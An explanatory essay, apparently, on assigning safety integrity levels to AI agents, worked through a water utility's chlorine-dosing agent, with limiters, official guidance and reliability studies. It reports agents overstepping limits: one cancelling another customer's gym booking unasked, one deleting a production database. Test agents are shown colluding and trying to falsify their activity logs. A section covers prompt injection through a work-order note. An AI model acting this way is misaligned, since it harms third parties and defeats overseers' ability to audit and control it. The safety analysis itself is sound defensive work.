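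If the utility removes the setpoint tool, the highest assurance level falls only from SIL 3 to SIL 2, because the agent still answers questions about dosing. Requiring an operator to approve each change would lower it to SIL 2 at best, and only if the operator also did the hand test ten times a day.

A conventional interlock works better. Suppose the dosing controller contains a simple limiter that rejects any setpoint outside a fixed safe range and fails 1 time in 2,000. The agent may then attempt one dangerous change every five years:

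0.2 × 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00001 outbreaks a year.

This is less demanding than SIL 1. The limiter works the same way when an operator enters the setpoint, so the agent's answers no longer need an assurance level either.

| | Setpoint changes | Answers | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | not fitted |
| Setpoint tool removed | not available | SIL 2 | not fitted |
| Limiter added | none | none | SIL 3 |

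The SIL 3 requirement now applies to the limiter, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The limiter also reduces the number of setpoint changes the agent must make without a dangerous one, under the 3/*p* rule, from 110 million to 55,000. A plant where one mistyped setpoint could cause an outbreak should have a limiter even without an agent.

As with the limits on the car's network, a simple limiter can remove much of the benefit of using AI. The limiter's minimum dose has to be safe for the dirtiest water the plant may treat, so on most days the agent saves less chlorine than it safely could.

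### Official advice for control systems and agents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies would probably object to the setpoint tool even with a limiter. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

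They also prefer the plant to send data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. The utility's agent could then read a copy of the logs on the business network, answer questions and file work orders. This protects the plant in a way that the limiter does not, because an attacker who took over an agent with access to the control network might reach pumps and valves as well as the chlorine dose.

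But an agent with read-only access can still give wrong answers. CISA and its partners recognise that a model can give operators false information, and suggest training staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. The hand test is one such check. The safest design would combine read-only access with the limiter.

CISA was also one of six agencies from five countries that wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's more general guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

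That is close to the method used for the water agent, but the agencies do not define severity classes or specify how much evidence each class needs. A utility following their advice would know to treat a setpoint change more carefully than a work order, but not whether a thousand successful tests were enough.

Other official work is at an earlier stage or broader in scope. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative covering agent standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), also from NIST, proposes a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems.

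Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and end-user responsibility. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added advice on automation bias and on systems with several agents.

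### An open-ended list of functions

An analyst can list a general-purpose agent's tools, but not everything that operators might ask it to do. Whatever the request, the water agent can affect the plant only through a work order, a setpoint or an answer. Any tool that the analyst has not graded should be unavailable to the agent.

This works only if the list covers everything the tools can do. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes an incident, reported by ABC News, in which an Australian user who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved the user up to third. He had not asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could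 not restore the reservation.

An analyst who looked at the gym's website would have listed "book a class" and "cancel your own booking". The agent used an operation that the website did not show but the server accepted. At the water utility, the analyst therefore has to test which commands the dosing controller accepts, as well as read the description of the setpoint tool. A tool that runs arbitrary code or controls a web browser is hard to grade because it can give the agent many other tools.

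The incident also shows that an action is reversible only if someone can reverse it in time. Gym staff could presumably have put the customer back on the list, but the agent had no way to do so. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports that Australia's cyber security agency responded by reminding organisations of its guidance on agents. In a more destructive case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

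### One level for the whole agent

Because equipment takes the highest level of any function it performs, the water agent as first designed would need SIL 3 even when it drafts a holiday rota. Some proposals for grading agents have the same effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four tiers by how serious and reversible a failure would be, and puts critical infrastructure in the top tier. Read literally, this would require the same safeguards for drafting the rota as for using the setpoint tool.

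The utility can avoid this by making the functions independent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for agents that read, agents that act and agents that coordinate the others. At the utility, one agent could answer questions without access to the dosing controller, and another could change setpoints and do nothing else.

Two copies of the same model may misread a sensor log in the same way, so their reasoning is not independent. The separation has to come from the conventional software that controls access. If that software denies the first agent access to the controller, the agent cannot change the dose, whatever mistake its model makes. Like the isolator in the nuclear plant, the access software has to meet the assurance level of the function it protects.

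### Harmless actions in a harmful order

Grading each action separately can miss the risk of combined actions. Filing a work order to clean the alarm's analyser is routine, and so is lowering the chlorine setpoint when the river is clear. If the agent does both and it rains overnight, the dose may be too low while the alarm is disconnected. The duty engineer's tenfold credit then no longer applies, and the setpoint function needs SIL 4.

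An analyst cannot check every sequence of actions an agent could take. An agent with 20 tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three actions, before counting the values it could enter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back to the control actions that could cause them. For the water utility, this could lead to a simple rule that conventional software locks the setpoint at a safe default whenever the alarm is out of service.

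STPA does not estimate how likely a loss is. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to add a number. They describe a failure as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and time. At each layer on the path, information or an action may be corrupted, delayed, missing, replayed or misused. The remaining risk of a path is

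risk = *F* × *R* × *E* × *S* × *A* / *K*,

where *F* is the frequency of the threat, *R* is how easily it can reach the system, *E* is how easily it can exploit a weakness, *S* is the severity of the final outcome and *A* is how far the failure spreads. *K* measures the controls. It is the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them.

In their simulated warehouse robot, a corrupted sensor reading leads to a late decision and an unsafe movement. The controls reduce the chance of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second from 77% to 51%, so *K* is about 1.5. For a simulated banking agent, *K* is about 1.3. Process engineers would recognise *K* as a risk reduction factor. The water plant's limiter would have a *K* of 2,000 on any path through the setpoint.

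The method is useful for comparing controls on the same path, and the robot's risk falls sharply as containment improves. But Karim and colleagues chose the parameters themselves and tested the method only in simulation. The final scores, about 2.6 million for the robot and 1 million for the bank, have no physical units, so nobody can compare them with a tolerable accident rate. The method also follows one path at a time and does not yet cover several agents with overlapping controls.

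### Advice that another system turns into action

The original design assigns SIL 2 to the agent's answers partly because an operator tests the water by hand. Suppose the utility later buys a scheduling program that reads the agent's daily summary and adjusts the chlorine dose automatically, and operators stop testing the water by hand. The agent's answers now need SIL 3, although the agent has not changed.

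The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar drift in a fictional company, where other agents gradually come to rely on a purchasing agent's output without checking it. The purchasing agent's owner may not know about those other agents.

One remedy is to grade an output by the most dangerous use anyone makes of it and to keep a register of the systems that receive it. Whoever connects a new system then has to repeat the analysis. This fits Lu and Bengio's description of the boundary of assurance as relative, since an agent and its safeguards can together become one component of a larger system that needs its own assurance. The register can miss cases where an employee copies the summary into another program by hand, so the limiter is still worth having.

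### Hostile text

An agent that reads text can mistake part of it for an instruction. A contractor's note on a work order might tell the agent to lower the chlorine setpoint and then disconnect the alarm. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 30 agents and 1,054 test cases in which attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on GPT-4. GPT-4 is now old, but newer agents that read outside text are also at risk.

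A failure rate from ordinary operation is of little use here, because an attacker chooses when the agent fails. Suppose that attackers take over the agent twice a year and order a dangerous dose each time. With the limiter and the alarm in place, this would cause an outbreak once in 10,000 years, which is ten times too often. If the attackers also used the agent to disconnect the alarm, there would be an outbreak once in 1,000 years. They might succeed more often still by having the agent read the maintenance log and wait until the limiter was out for testing.

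It is safest to assume that an attacker can make the agent do anything its tools permit. The utility should therefore not count on the model behaving well, and should rely on safeguards the agent cannot change. Using separate agents for reading and acting helps if the acting agent never sees outside text. The reading agent could pass it only a few numbers in a fixed format, which conventional software would check, although an attacker could still influence those numbers. The plant should also lock the setpoint whenever the limiter is out of service.

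### One model at two hundred plants

If 200 utilities use the same model, one faulty update could make every agent choose too low a dose after the next storm. No single plant's hazard analysis would show the scale of this common-cause failure.

Suppose each of the 200 plants meets its target of one outbreak in 100,000 years. If the failures are independent, an outbreak will happen somewhere about every 500 years. If they all come from the shared model, 200 outbreaks will happen at once every 100,000 years. The average number is the same, but the second case is much worse, because towns could not borrow clean water, laboratories or hospital beds from each other. An analyst who wanted the shared failure to be 200 times rarer, in proportion to its size, would allow it once in 20 million years.

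The supplier can reduce this risk by updating a few plants first and waiting long enough to see how the new version handles unusual weather. Utilities can keep conventional control ready to take over, as CISA and its partners advise. The limiters also need to be independent of the model and of each other, since 200 limiters that download their settings from the same server share another common cause of failure.

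The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. This could catch occasional slips, but it would be less likely to catch a mistake that the agents share because they use the same model.

Agents can also lose their independence by communicating. Lu and Bengio report that before and during OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 test agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. Some also tested ways to make their activity records show a different command from the one they had run. Agents should therefore be unable to alter the records that people use to check them.

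### A grade from autonomy and impact

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method, designed for engineering work, for grading language models. It rates autonomy as assisted, guided, supervised or fully automated, and impact as low, medium or high. The two ratings together give one of four risk classes, from minimal to high, and each class calls for more validation and oversight than the one below.

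In the first of two worked examples, a tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests changes is rated low risk. It has medium impact and is classed as guided because an engineer must approve each change. In the second, a system that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is rated high risk because it is fully automated and has high impact. Classing the second system as fully automated is sensible even though it only gives an answer, because its users cannot check that answer and their presence should not count as oversight.

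The first example shows the scheme's main weakness. Otten and colleagues assume that any error will be detected immediately because the engineer approves every change, but the medical experiments suggest otherwise. A utility that applied the scheme could call the agent's dosing advice "guided" whether or not operators tested the water by hand. The scheme also has no measure of whether a model is reliable enough for its class, and its developers acknowledge that it needs validation.

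### How reliable agents have been in tests

The best evidence on agents' reliability comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They had the agents attempt every task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made some tool calls fail.

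They used twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | whether performance survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
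| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

An agent that succeeds at a task with probability *p* has an outcome consistency of (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, but an agent that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. If an agent always failed after heavy rain, a plant could switch to manual control at those times, but it could not plan for failures that come and go under the same conditions.

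Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved only slightly, but accuracy rose much more. The reliability gain was moderate on customer service and very small on the general tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the same request. At the utility, two operators who asked the same question in different words might get different advice. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but not consistently better at recognising which answers were wrong.

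Newer models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. The researchers multiply the frequency of violations by their average severity, and keep the result out of the overall score so that good performance elsewhere cannot hide a rare but severe violation. This is wise, because an agent that committed the worst kind of violation on 1 task in 100 would still score 0.99 for safety.

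Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy and that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves a trial. Their study gives utilities a good way to compare agents, but not a way to show that an agent meets a SIL. They used only one software set-up for each group of tasks, relied on a language model to judge violations, and did not test the agents against attacks.

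There are also far too few test runs. Five attempts at each of 26 customer-service tasks make 130 runs. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of them and the runs were independent, the 3/*p* rule would only support a claim that the violation rate is at most about 1 in 43. The water agent with a limiter is allowed at most one dangerous change in about 18,000, which takes 55,000 trials to show. The utility could get that many by replaying 15 years of its own sensor logs, if the logs were accurate and included enough storms.
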